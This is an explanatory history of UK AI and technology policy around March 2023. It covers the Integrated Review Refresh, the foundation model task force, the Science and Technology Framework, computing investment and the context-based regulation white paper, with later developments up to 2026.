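# UK AI policy in early 2023: the Integrated Review Refresh and its context

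## British technology and security policy before March 2023

The Integrated Review Refresh is a strategy paper on security and foreign policy that the British government published on 13 March 2023. It updated the Integrated Review of 2021, which had brought defence, diplomacy, overseas aid, trade and parts of science policy under one plan. Most of the Refresh concerns Russia, China, NATO and the defence budget, but ministers also listed artificial intelligence (AI) among five technologies in which they wanted a lasting edge over other states. They also announced a task force on foundation models, the type of AI behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The Refresh matters to the history of AI policy mainly because this task force became an AI safety research body within months.

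The task force was a small item at the time. The UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023) mentions it in one sentence of the headline conclusions, in the fourteenth of fifteen points. Its inclusion in a security paper still mattered, because ministers use such papers to consider who controls a technology, which foreign suppliers the country depends on and whether rivals are ahead. Other officials were covering questions of fairness, such as how algorithms treat job applicants, in separate documents.

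Neither review is current policy any longer. The government meant the Refresh to guide its decisions until the next general election. Labour won that election in July 2024, and the new government published its own National Security Strategy in June 2025.

### The Integrated Review of 2021

British governments have reviewed their strategy every five years or so since 2010, as the historian Hew Strachan notes in *Global Britain in a competitive age*. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced the next review in February 2020, a few weeks after the UK left the European Union, and promised that it would be broader than previous ones. The pandemic delayed its publication until 16 March 2021.

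In the UK government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), ministers argued that Britain had spent a decade trying to preserve the international system that grew up after the Cold War, and that defending the status quo would no longer do. They expected four trends to shape the years to 2030. Power would shift between countries, above all towards China and the Indo-Pacific. States would compete over the rules and institutions of the international order itself, which the review calls systemic competition. Technology would change fast. And problems that cross borders, such as climate change and pandemics, would get worse. From this they drew four goals for the period to 2025:

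- sustaining strategic advantage through science and technology
- shaping the open international order of the future
- strengthening security and defence at home and overseas
- building resilience at home and overseas

Science was an unusual place for a British security review to start. The government argued that the ability to develop and exploit technology would be an "increasingly important metric of global power", bringing economic, political and military advantages, and that the other three goals depended on it. Ministers also acknowledged that, although British research was strong, support often fell away before companies could bring an idea to market, and the intellectual property then sometimes moved abroad.

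Because a country of Britain's size cannot lead in every technology, the government adopted a framework called "own-collaborate-access" to decide its role in each. Britain could own a technology by leading in it from discovery through to large-scale manufacture, collaborate by contributing something distinctive to shared work, or access it from elsewhere through deals and relationships. Ministers would give priority to fields that promised large social or economic benefits, and to those where Britain could lead or where relying on suppliers outside its alliances carried too much risk. In a short case study on AI, they claimed an early lead for Britain and pointed to a partnership with industry and universities worth nearly £1 billion. They did not choose among the three approaches for AI, and still had not done so when foundation models became a political subject two years later.

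### The National AI Strategy and the first regulation paper

On 22 September 2021, six months after the review, the government published its ten-year *National AI Strategy*. The strategy rests on three assumptions: that progress in AI depends on people, data, finance and computing power, all of them scarce; that AI would spread through most of the economy; and that regulation would have to keep pace. Ministers put public investment in AI since 2014 at more than £2.3 billion, excluding defence, and ranked the UK third in the world for private investment in AI companies, behind the United States and China. Much of the strategy is about skills, visas, exports and commercialisation.

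Towards the end of the document, ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk from "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which they expected to change Britain and other countries in ways nobody could predict. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, not just in one field. Researchers use "non-aligned" for an AI system that doesn't pursue the ends people intend, not in the diplomatic sense of a country outside military blocs. A non-aligned AGI would be capable enough to do great damage while pursuing other ends.

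An earlier page of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* supports this reading. It mentions concern about "non-human-aligned systems" and adds that this concern is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The strategy's footnotes cite *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine pursuing a badly specified objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

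Under the National AI Strategy, the Office for AI, the small government unit in charge of the strategy, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments and help set up a way to monitor for new ones. Officials would also work with defence, the security services and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. Ministers did not specify funding for these tasks, and they said their first concern was the effects of systems already in use. People who worried about AGI were still pleased. In the discussion *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy released today*, on an effective altruism forum, one reader thought it was great that the government had made catastrophic risk an explicit part of its agenda.

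The strategy left the decision on regulation to a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) due in early 2022. The existing position dated from 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a general AI law would be inappropriate and that each sector's regulators were best placed to act. Ministers still saw good reasons for this in 2021. They argued that harms from AI were often old harms in a new form, that uses varied too widely for one statute to cover in detail, and that a regulator could respond to a particular harm faster than Parliament could agree on a general regime. They also admitted that separate regulators might contradict each other, overlap or leave gaps.

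The white paper did not appear in early 2022. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) instead published a shorter outline, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), on 18 July that year, eleven days after Johnson announced his resignation. The government had already relied on existing regulators for four years, and DCMS proposed giving them a common framework of six principles, which each would interpret for its own field. AI should be safe; it should be technically secure and work as designed; it should be suitably transparent and explainable; its makers and users should consider fairness; an identifiable person or company should be responsible for it; and people should be able to contest its results. A financial regulator and a medical regulator could therefore reach different views of what fairness required.

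DCMS also declined to write a general definition of AI, unlike the European Commission, which had included one in its draft law of April 2021. Instead, it identified two properties that make AI hard to regulate, adaptiveness and autonomy. An adaptive system has learnt its behaviour from data, so its reasoning may be hard to explain. An autonomous system acts without a person's continuing control, so it may be hard to assign responsibility for what it does. The principles would not be legally binding at first, though DCMS did not rule out legislation later.

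The department acknowledged practical difficulties. The Information Commissioner's Office could fine organisations that broke data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine those that broke equality law, and some regulators lacked staff who understood AI. The department also told regulators to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and to leave low or hypothetical risks alone. This seemed to exclude the risk of non-aligned AGI, which was still hypothetical in 2022, although the government had said ten months earlier that it took that risk seriously. DCMS promised to consider how to monitor long-term risks but did not assign the task to any regulator.

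### Foundation models and ChatGPT

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on a vast quantity of data and that they or others can then adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021. Engineers trained most earlier systems for one purpose, such as filtering spam or finding tumours in scans, on examples chosen for that purpose. A language model, the best-known kind of foundation model, starts with a much more general task. It predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and its internal settings change slightly after each error. A model that has become good at this can translate, summarise, write computer code and answer questions. Adapting it to a particular job takes a smaller round of extra training, or sometimes just an instruction in ordinary English. The first stage is by far the more expensive, so a few companies build the models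 and many others build products on them.

British officials knew about large language models before the technology became famous. A footnote to DCMS's July 2022 paper defined them and named OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA. The paper also described a hypothetical start-up that had built a customer-service product on such a model and hoped to move into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but could not tell what complying with the rules would cost. Officials did not discuss who should be responsible for the underlying model, which another company would often have made and which each regulator would encounter only indirectly.

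On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a model of this kind. Researchers had used similar models for years, but now anyone with a web browser could try one for free, and within weeks millions of people had. Ministers could see a single product that drafted essays, wrote software and offered medical advice, and that did not fall within any single regulator's remit. They could also see that it was American-owned, as was DeepMind, the London company that the government liked to present as proof of British strength.

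In the March 2023 Refresh, ministers described foundation models as "a rapidly-advancing type of AI" with far-reaching implications for British security and prosperity, and promised a task force to build national capability in them. The announcement does not mention ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's influence can only be inferred from the timing, but it is hard to think of another event in those eight months to explain the change.

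### Sunak, Donelan and the science council

Liz Truss succeeded Johnson as prime minister in September 2022 and served for seven weeks. Rishi Sunak, Johnson's former chancellor, replaced her on 25 October.

On 7 February 2023 Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), one of four major changes to the machinery of government set out in the UK government's *Making government deliver for the British people* (2023). Until then a junior minister had held the science brief within a large business department, which Sunak broke up. Michelle Donelan became DSIT's first secretary of state, with a seat in the Cabinet. Times Higher Education judged in *Michelle Donelan to lead new science department in UK government* (2023) that science now had a far stronger position in government. DSIT also took over responsibility for AI from DCMS. Donelan told the House of Commons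 on 7 March, in her *2023 Statement on the Science and Technology Framework* (2023), that the department had a single mission, to make the UK a "science and technology superpower". Johnson had set the same ambition in nearly the same words in the 2021 review.

The National Science and Technology Council, a committee of senior ministers, sat above the departments. Johnson had announced it in June 2021 to direct science policy from the centre, and he chaired it. A House of Lords committee complained in August 2022 that the council had met only three times, and Truss scrapped it the following month, according to Guernsey Press, in *Prime Minister scraps science policy body in cabinet shake-up* (2022). In October her government brought it back under the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, but as an "interministerial group", a step down from a Cabinet committee, as Times Higher Education reported in *Kwarteng-led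 UK science council downgraded to advisory body* (2022). Sunak took the chair in early November, which Research Professional News, in *Prime minister brings back top-level NSTC*, described as returning science to the highest level of government.

For much of the period after 2021, the British government had few structures for pursuing the first goal of its security strategy. That changed in March 2023 with the Science and Technology Framework. The day after DSIT published it, Donelan told the Commons that the framework divided the work into ten strands, that a lead department would draw up a plan for each, and that the council would hold those departments to account.

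### Why the government reopened the 2021 review

In the Refresh, the UK government kept the four trends from the 2021 review and endorsed the review's broad direction, but concluded that events had moved faster than expected and that defence and security needed more money.

The government's first reason for updating the 2021 Integrated Review was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022. The review had called Russia the most acute threat to British security. The war made that threat far more immediate, brought large-scale land warfare back to Europe and raised household energy bills in Britain. Ministers next cited China's more aggressive stance in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait and its deepening partnership with Russia. They now regarded systemic competition as the main cause of worsening security.

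Competition over technology had also intensified. The United States had passed its CHIPS and Science Act, and the European Union was preparing a Chips Act of its own, both meant to bring semiconductor manufacturing home with public money. More governments were restricting exports of sensitive technology or requiring companies to keep data within their borders. In the case for reopening the review, AI was an example of a technology whose progress and wider availability had made it easier to harm a country from a distance. No part of that case depended on AI alone. The government would still have had ample reason to publish a Refresh if ChatGPT had never appeared, though it would probably not have included a task force on foundation models.

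### Timeline, 2021 to 2023

- 16 March 2021: The government publishes the Integrated Review.
- June 2021: Boris Johnson announces the National Science and Technology Council.
- 22 September 2021: The government publishes the National AI Strategy.
- 24 February 2022: Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- 18 July 2022: DCMS publishes its policy paper on regulating AI.
- 25 October 2022: Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister.
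- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 7 February 2023: Sunak creates DSIT and appoints Michelle Donelan to lead it.
- 6 March 2023: DSIT publishes the Science and Technology Framework.
- 13 March 2023: The government publishes the Refresh and announces a task force on foundation models.
- 29 March 2023: DSIT publishes the white paper on AI regulation.
- April 2023: The government names the new body the Foundation Model Taskforce.
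- September 2023: The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

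## Strategic advantage: AI in the Refresh and the Science and Technology Framework

The Refresh and the Science and Technology Framework appeared a week apart in March 2023, and both depend on the idea of strategic advantage. The Refresh defines it as "the UK's relative ability to achieve our objectives compared to our competitors". Because the definition is relative, Britain would gain no strategic advantage if AI made every country richer at the same rate. It would gain an advantage only if British companies, soldiers or officials could do things with AI that rivals could not, or if other countries came to need something that Britain supplied. Ministers wanted strategic advantage partly because they believed it helps a country keep its freedom of action and makes it harder to coerce.

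The competitors are mainly other states, engaged in the systemic competition over the international order that ministers had described in 2021. This competition takes place both above and below the threshold of armed conflict, so it includes arguments in technical standards committees as well as naval stand-offs. Ministers wanted to work with a growing group of "middle-ground powers" that they expected to avoid choosing sides, and did not think the competition divided the world into two blocs.

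### AI in the four pillars

The plan in the Refresh has four pillars: shaping the international environment, deterring and defending against threats, reducing vulnerabilities at home, and generating strategic advantage. The Refresh names AI in the first and last pillars, in the prime minister's foreword, and in the account of what had changed since 2021, each time in a different role.

In the foreword, Rishi Sunak treated AI as a national strength and called Britain a top-five nation in innovation, AI and cyber, without saying who ranked it. In its account of changes since 2021, the Refresh described AI as a means of doing harm from a distance, sometimes anonymously. It then immediately discussed spyware, ransomware and offensive cyber tools, so the danger the UK government had in mind was people misusing technology.

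Under the first pillar, AI is a field in which states compete to write the rules. A country that shapes a technical standard early can give its companies a head start and build its political preferences into products that others use. Ministers accused authoritarian states of doing this by supplying digital infrastructure abroad and promoting state control in international bodies. Britain would respond through the G7, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and its AI Standards Hub. It would also try to win over "digital deciders", countries that have not chosen between an open and a state-controlled model.

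The Refresh lists AI as one of five priority technologies under its fourth pillar. The headline announcement of a task force on foundation models doesn't mention ChatGPT, but in the longer passage under this pillar, ministers wrote that the launch of ChatGPT and the announcement of Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had shown the potential of such models. This confirms that the two chatbots prompted the policy, which the timing alone could only suggest. Ministers also planned to use AI themselves, in a new hub for analysing publicly available intelligence.

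### Competition over technology, and China

Ministers described the countries behind the new chips acts, export controls and data rules as seeking "technological advantage or autonomy". Advantage means being ahead of other countries, while autonomy means being able to manage without them, even with a worse product. The new policies show that other governments were spending and restricting more, but not that British AI was falling behind. The Refresh contains no measure of AI capability that could show that.

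Britain's measures were smaller. The UK government had issued 14 final orders in 2022 under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers or set conditions on them. It also promised to consult on export controls for sensitive emerging technology. Its semiconductor strategy followed in May 2023, with up to £1 billion over ten years, according to the progress report in DSIT's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2024).

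The policy on China had three strands: protect, align and engage. For technology, protection meant guarding supply chains, university research and Britain's ability to gain an advantage through science. Ministers had already begun removing surveillance equipment from government sites where the Chinese state might obtain sensitive data, and now launched a review of the laws that protect universities. Alignment meant acting with allies, because ministers admitted that Britain alone had "limited agency" over Beijing's choices. Engagement covered trade, investment and shared problems such as climate and global health. AI was not among the subjects ministers proposed to discuss with China. National security would come first where the aims conflicted, which makes a research partnership in AI harder to defend than one in a field such as crop science.

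### What the Refresh leaves out

The Refresh does not discuss AI systems that might escape human control. It uses the phrase "existential threats" once, for climate change and biodiversity loss. In the National AI Strategy, published eighteen months earlier, the same party in government had written that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. The Refresh lists that strategy among its supporting documents, so the position formally stood, but someone who read only the Refresh would not have learned of it.

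The Refresh comes closest to a policy on dangerous AI in a passage on arms control under its second pillar, though the passage does not name AI. The UK government wanted a new arms control agenda that covered more kinds of weapon and involved others besides states. Companies and technologists would help governments understand the risks of dual-use (civilian and military) technologies and set standards for them. The agenda emphasised regulating behaviour, as Britain had already proposed at the United Nations for cyberspace and outer space, though ministers did not rule out formal limits on capabilities. Regulating behaviour suits software, because copies of a program are harder for inspectors to count than missiles. It also assumes that the danger comes from what states choose to do with a technology.

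### Five technologies out of fifty

The Refresh took its list of priority technologies from DSIT's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2023), published on 6 March. The list consisted of AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. Officials chose these five from more than fifty candidates, using eight criteria. Four concerned what a technology could do for the environment, health, the digital economy, and defence and national security. The other four were the technology's market potential, how Britain compared with other countries, its relevance to threats and resilience, and whether it was "foundational". The National Science and Technology Council would review the list every year, with a "high bar" for major changes.

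DSIT called the method "robust and repeatable", but it did not publish the scores, the weights or the names of the technologies it rejected. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the exercise or tell by what margin AI qualified. The criteria also allowed a technology to score well either because Britain was strong in it or because Britain was dangerously dependent on others for it, and those situations call for different policies.

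Choosing technologies was one strand of the Framework. The other nine were tools for helping them along:

- **Signalling:** ministers would advertise British strengths, and wanted the share of people who think science can create more work opportunities to rise from 57% to at least 80%.
- **Research and development:** public spending would reach £20 billion a year by 2024/25 and draw in private money.
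- **Skills:** schools, universities and the visa system would supply more scientists and engineers.
- **Finance:** pension funds would put more into growing technology companies, so that fewer had to look abroad for capital.
- **Procurement:** each department would reserve part of its purchasing for innovative products.
- **International work:** diplomats would gain technical expertise and build research partnerships.
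- **Infrastructure:** researchers would get better laboratories, data and computing.
- **Regulation and standards:** Britain would set rules for the critical technologies early, starting with a white paper on AI.
- **The public sector:** departments would use new tools, including large language models, and half the recruits to the civil service's graduate scheme would have science or engineering degrees.

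### Own, collaborate, access

DSIT promised a plan for each of the five technologies, guided by the 2021 review's "own, collaborate, access" scheme. Under that scheme, the government's role depends on the category. To own a technology, it might offer better funding and regulation from laboratory to market. To collaborate, it would look for partners, and to gain access, it might invest in companies. The categories overlap because, according to the review, owning a technology always involves some collaboration and access.

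None of these documents applies the scheme to a large AI model, so the following example is not government policy. Building such a model takes advanced chips, a data centre to run them in and people with rare skills.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Britain could not own that industry soon enough to matter for policy. It could collaborate in chip design, where it has strengths, but it would rely on purchase contracts and good relations with Washington for access to the chips themselves. Compute is easier to own. The state can pay for a supercomputer on British soil and decide who uses it, though the processors inside would still come from abroad. If the supply of new chips stopped, the machine would become obsolete slowly and keep working for some years, which would give Britain time to respond.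 Skilled staff involve all three approaches, because British universities train them, joint projects share them and visas bring them in. Graduates can still move to California or join an American-owned laboratory in London.

The scheme gives a separate answer for each ingredient of AI, and the scarcest ingredient limits what Britain can do with the rest. The 2021 criteria also allow a good deal of dependence on allies, because the risk they rule out is reliance on "non-allied sources of supply". American chips easily pass that test, but it will seem too weak to anyone who thinks an ally might one day ration them.

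### The argument and its critics

The policy depends on the claims that technology is a main source of national power, that other countries are eroding Britain's position, and that the state can identify and build the strengths that matter.

DSIT made the strongest version of the claim about power, calling science and technology "the major driver of prosperity, power and history-making events this century". The Refresh offers some evidence for this from Ukraine, where technology and information warfare had helped hold back a larger aggressor. But ministers also drew a more traditional lesson from the war and set aside £2 billion for ammunition stockpiles and the factories that supply them. They also wrote that British influence rested "above all" on economic strength, to which technology is only one contributor. In *The best national security that (no) money can buy?*, a commentary for the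 Centre for European Reform, Bond warned of a strategy that was "all mouth and no trousers" and thought the real gap was between the threats and the money available to meet them.

The official evidence on Britain's position is mixed. In the Refresh, ministers cited China's growing power, protectionism and pressure on the British economy. In her foreword to the Framework, Michelle Donelan added that France and Germany were investing further and faster. The same documents also cite a technology sector worth a trillion dollars, four of the world's top ten universities and fourth place in the Global Innovation Index. These figures describe the size and quality of a research system, but they are weak evidence of whether Britain could obtain what it needed in a crisis, which is what strategic advantage is supposed to secure. Bond noticed that the Refresh had dropped the promise to become a science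 superpower, which was still prominent in the Framework a week earlier, and aimed only to "keep pace with strategic competitors". He thought even that was ambitious, given how little the country spent on research.

The claim about the state's ability to choose technologies has the least support from past experience. In *The Science and Technology Framework*, written for the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research, Rathbone (2023) welcomed the Framework, particularly because ministers had explained their choices. But he recalled that earlier governments had announced eight "great technologies" and then seven strategic ones, and neither list had lasted long. The new list of five technologies would help only if ministers stuck to it. DSIT's answer was the high bar for changing the list. Ministers could add that most of the Framework's tools, such as better science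 teaching, would be useful even if they had chosen the wrong five.

### New money and Horizon Europe

DSIT announced £370 million with the Framework and described it as new funding. Rathbone compared this with the £1.6 billion that the research budget had lost a few weeks earlier, which was originally meant for joining European research programmes. When MPs pressed Donelan about the loss, she did not promise to restore the money.

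Donelan itemised the spending in a written statement, *Science and Technology Update*. It included £250 million for AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology together, £50 million for laboratories, up to £50 million to attract private and philanthropic partners, £10 million for a seed fund and £9 million for a quantum computing company. Those items come to £369 million, which is almost certainly the advertised total. She did not specify AI's share of the £250 million. A week later, the Refresh described projects worth "around £500 million in new and existing funding". Adding the £117 million Donelan also announced for training AI researchers gives £486 million, which may explain the larger figure. The £20 billion a year for research was an existing pledge that the chancellor had repeated the previous autumn.

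Scientists were at least as worried about Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, which Britain had expected to join after Brexit. Chemistry World's *Science superpower strategy welcomed but concerns over UK association to Horizon persist* reported that many of them thought the government's hesitation put its ambitions at risk. Rathbone called Horizon's omission from the Framework "a huge gap" and argued that membership would also help Britain collaborate with the rest of the world. Donelan replied that the government was open to talks, but that the EU had caused two years of delay and had not yet proposed financial terms for joining a seven-year programme more than two years late. In the meantime she extended a guarantee that the government would fund British winners of Horizon grants. The financial objection was reasonable, but the two sides eventually agreed on a price,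 and Britain joined in January 2024.

### The exascale computer

The largest sum for AI came two days after the Refresh, in the Budget of 15 March 2023, which contained about £900 million for computing. The money was for an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion calculations per second, and a separate computing resource for AI researchers. Donelan had announced both on 6 March without giving a price, in response to an independent review of Britain's computing needs. By February 2024, after a further £500 million for AI computing, DSIT put the total announced at more than £1.5 billion. It had chosen Bristol for an AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, and Edinburgh for the exascale machine.

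Labour suspended the Edinburgh project in the summer of 2024, weeks after taking office (Quantum Zeitgeist, *Edinburgh Supercomputer Receives £750m Funding Boost for AI and Scientific Research*). The university had already spent about £30 million on a building for it, according to Particle.news' *UK Reinstates £750 Million Funding for Edinburgh Supercomputer*. In June 2025 ministers reversed the decision, promising up to £750 million for Edinburgh and another £1 billion to expand AI computing twentyfold (UK government, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*).

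Construction began in June 2026. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, expects the machine to be about fifty times as powerful as the present national supercomputer (*UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh*, 2026). Builders had completed the frame by 22 September, but the centre was still choosing a supplier that autumn. EPCC (2026) expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028, almost five years after the Budget that first funded it and a year later than press reports suggested when the project was revived. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the project "sovereign computing power" that would spare Britain from "relying on others". It will be sovereign in the sense that a British public body will own and run it. Ministers announced a separate £750 million for a national AI supercomputer in June 2026 as part of an AI Hardware Plan, according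 to Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026).

### The Framework since 2025

Labour replaced the Framework on 28 April 2025 but kept most of its structure. The UK government's *Science and Technology Framework* (2025) has the same ten strands and five technologies, though it renames future telecommunications "advanced connectivity technologies". Patrick Vallance may be one reason for the continuity. He advised the Conservative government on technology when it published the original, and became Labour's science minister in 2024. In *Lord Vallance speech to London Tech Week*, he recalled telling the new prime minister that a country cannot have above-average growth without science and technology companies.

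Labour's update changed the Framework's purpose more than its contents. Derby (2025), in *What has changed in the new Science and Technology Framework?*, a comparison for CaSE, found that Labour had dropped the 2030 deadline, the superpower goal, the lead departments and many specific commitments. The 2023 Framework was a plan with dates, while its successor is closer to a checklist for ministers writing other plans, chiefly the Industrial Strategy. The new text no longer includes "own, collaborate, access". In *DSIT publishes its updated Science and Tech Framework*, the trade body techUK welcomed the stability but urged the government to concentrate on delivery. Two months later, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* set a new target for Britain to be, by 2035, one of the three best places in the world to start and expand a technology business.

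The April 2025 text is still the latest version, but the government and the department responsible for science have changed again. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and science now belongs to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* notes. This reunites science with business, which Sunak had separated in February 2023. Chatham House's *Can a Burnham government make Britain a global leader in science* (2026), published shortly before Burnham took office, argues that Britain cannot match the United States or China and should not attempt self-sufficiency. It complains that priorities have shifted with each change of leadership and that ministers have replaced funding programmes before they could mature. As a counterexample, it cites the quantum strategy of March 2023, which had measurable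 objectives and, by DSIT's account, £2.5 billion over ten years, and it recommends the same treatment for AI.

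## Regulation by context: the AI white paper of 29 March 2023

Sixteen days after the Refresh, DSIT published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that ministers had originally promised for early 2022. It proposed that regulators judge an AI system by what people use it for and what harm that use could do, whatever its technology. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan gave the example of a chatbot. Asking it to summarise a long article carries very different risks from asking it for medical advice, so she thought a single rule for chatbots would make little sense.

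### How the scheme was meant to work

Ministers still identified AI by the two properties DCMS had chosen in July 2022: it learns its behaviour from data, and it can act without continuous human control. Each regulator could use these properties to define AI for its own field. Ministers expected this approach to go out of date more slowly than a statutory definition, though regulators might disagree about whether a product counted as AI.

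The white paper also rejected labelling whole sectors or technologies as high risk. For example, software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless even in critical infrastructure. Regulators would also have to consider the benefits lost by not using AI, such as where it could make heavy industry safer.

The European Union was taking a different approach. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, describes the EU's draft AI Act. The law would ban some applications outright, impose strict requirements on those in sensitive sectors such as healthcare and transport, and place fewer requirements on the rest. The maker of a medical chatbot would therefore have legal duties in the EU because of its product's category, whereas in Britain its duties would depend on existing law and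 on how the relevant regulator interpreted five general principles.

Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator because they thought it would get in the way of the existing ones, and they planned no new law at first. The government expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, once regulators had tried them out and Parliament had time. The duty would be light, since a regulator could consider a principle, decide that its sector needed no action and still comply. If regulators managed well without the duty, ministers would not introduce it.

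A central team in government would do work that no single regulator could do alone. It would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, check whether regulators were contradicting each other and evaluate the whole scheme. It would also support a "sandbox", in which regulators help companies bring new products to market. Ministers planned to issue guidance to regulators within six months, but the draft risk register and a first version of all the central functions would take a year or more.

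### What the five principles ask

DCMS had proposed six principles in 2022. DSIT merged safety with security, which left five:

- Safety, security and robustness: companies should look for risks throughout a system's life, and regulators may require them to test it regularly.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, in as much detail as the risk justifies. An engineer designing a self-driving car needs to understand how it makes decisions, while a passenger only needs to know how to use it safely.
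- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unfairly, undermine anyone's legal rights or distort a market. Each regulator explains what this means in its field.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, and that organisation may have to produce records, impact assessments or audits to prove that it took care.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision, and regulators should tell them how.

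The last principle is weaker than it sounds, because ministers said the scheme would create no new rights or routes to redress for the time being. The principles can also conflict. For instance, an auditor may need sensitive personal data that privacy law protects to check whether an algorithm treats ethnic groups fairly. Ministers left regulators to settle such conflicts.

The white paper uses an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, to illustrate how its principles might work. The company sells software that shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have seldom hired. Under the scheme, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the inspectorate for employment agencies would issue joint guidance on testing for bias, informing applicants and handling complaints. The company would then have one document to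 follow instead of piecing together several sets of rules. The guidance would not give any of the three bodies new powers to enforce it.

### One chatbot, several uses

Donelan did not take her chatbot example further, but the scheme's logic suggests what would happen if a company sold the chatbot to office workers and it left a crucial paragraph out of a summary. No regulator has general responsibility for bad summaries. The Information Commissioner could act if the company mishandled personal data, and a paying customer might have a claim under consumer law, although ministers admitted they did not yet know how well it covered AI. In most cases nobody would intervene, and the omission would do little harm because the reader could check the original article.

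Another company might build the same model into an app that tells patients how to treat their symptoms. If the company intends the app for diagnosis or treatment, it will probably count as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency could then act against the company as the manufacturer and, if necessary, have the app withdrawn. A general-purpose chatbot that happens to answer medical questions is a harder case, even though its bad advice is just as dangerous to a patient who follows it, because whether a product counts as a medical device depends heavily on the purpose its maker declares.

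The Ada Lovelace Institute asked a law firm, AWO, to examine a third use, in which the Department for Work and Pensions deploys a chatbot built on a foundation model to advise people claiming benefits. AWO assumed that the white paper's proposals and a pending data protection bill would both take effect. It thought a regulator "very unlikely" to prevent harm, because enforcement would fall entirely to the Information Commissioner, who takes a light approach to public bodies. Claimants would also struggle to discover what had gone wrong, though they could appeal without going to court. In a comparable case about mortgages, AWO rated the chance of preventing harm as medium, because the Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers and oversees only one sector. People using the same technology would therefore get quite different protection, depending on how strong the responsible regulator was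 as well as on how much harm they might suffer.

### When the fault lies in the model

The problem is harder if the medical app gives a dangerous dose because the underlying model learnt it in training. The app's maker can add a filter or change supplier, but it usually can't retrain the model. Other companies' products may have the same error because they use the same model, and their regulators would each discover it separately.

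The white paper's section on foundation models noted that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product adapted from it, and that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. Regulators might issue guidance or requirements for developers of these models, but ministers called specific regulatory action at that point "premature". They would monitor the models and promote technical standards and independent testing. One idea was to measure the compute that developers used for training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. Compute is much easier to measure than data or talent, but the white paper warned that it would reveal less about who had powerful models if open-source development spread.

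Ministers started from the sensible rule that legal responsibility along the AI supply chain should fall on whoever can best identify, assess and reduce a risk. In the case of the dangerous dose, that would often be the model's developer. But they feared that placing too much responsibility on developers, whose models other companies could use in many ways, would hamper innovation, and that placing too much on businesses using AI would discourage them from adopting it. They concluded that it was too soon to change the law on liability, so responsibility stayed where existing law put it.

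Eleven months after the white paper, the UK government's formal consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), illustrated where liability often falls. In its example, a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which has built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The tool discriminates because the model learnt from biased employment records. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable. It could hold the British supplier liable only in limited circumstances, and holding the company that trained the model liable would be difficult.

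### Severe but unlikely risks

The white paper plans for a central risk team to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and biosecurity risks from AI. This was progress, because DCMS had not given anyone this job in 2022.

In the same passage, ministers wrote that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk". This is reasonable for consumer products, which fail often enough for regulators to learn from the failures. DSIT wanted the risk team to learn this way, by studying how other industries record accidents and near misses. Learning from past failures helps much less with a catastrophe that has never happened and might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Ministers also gave no estimate of the probability they called low.

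### The case for waiting

Ministers chose not to legislate mainly because they thought early law would burden companies, the technology was changing too fast, and existing regulators knew their sectors best.

The worry about burdens was mostly about small companies, since the great majority of British digital businesses employ fewer than fifty people. But many companies told the government that requirements conflicted and that they were unsure which rules applied. A clear statute might have helped with both problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argued that fragmented rules raise the cost of compliance and discourage businesses from adopting AI. It added that large developers could use their market power to push legal risk onto smaller customers. This would hurt Britain in particular, because its strengths lie more in applying AI than in building the underlying models.

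Ministers also believed that public trust encourages adoption, and survey evidence on trust supported legislation. The institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 62% of people in Britain would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations guided its use. In its 2024 response, the UK government accepted part of this criticism. It presented the Count Your Pennies example as a case of unclear liability holding back adoption, and argued that any future obligations should fall on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Such a law would place little direct burden on a start-up with twenty employees, so the argument about burdens is a reason to oppose a broad AI act but not a short one aimed at leading developers.

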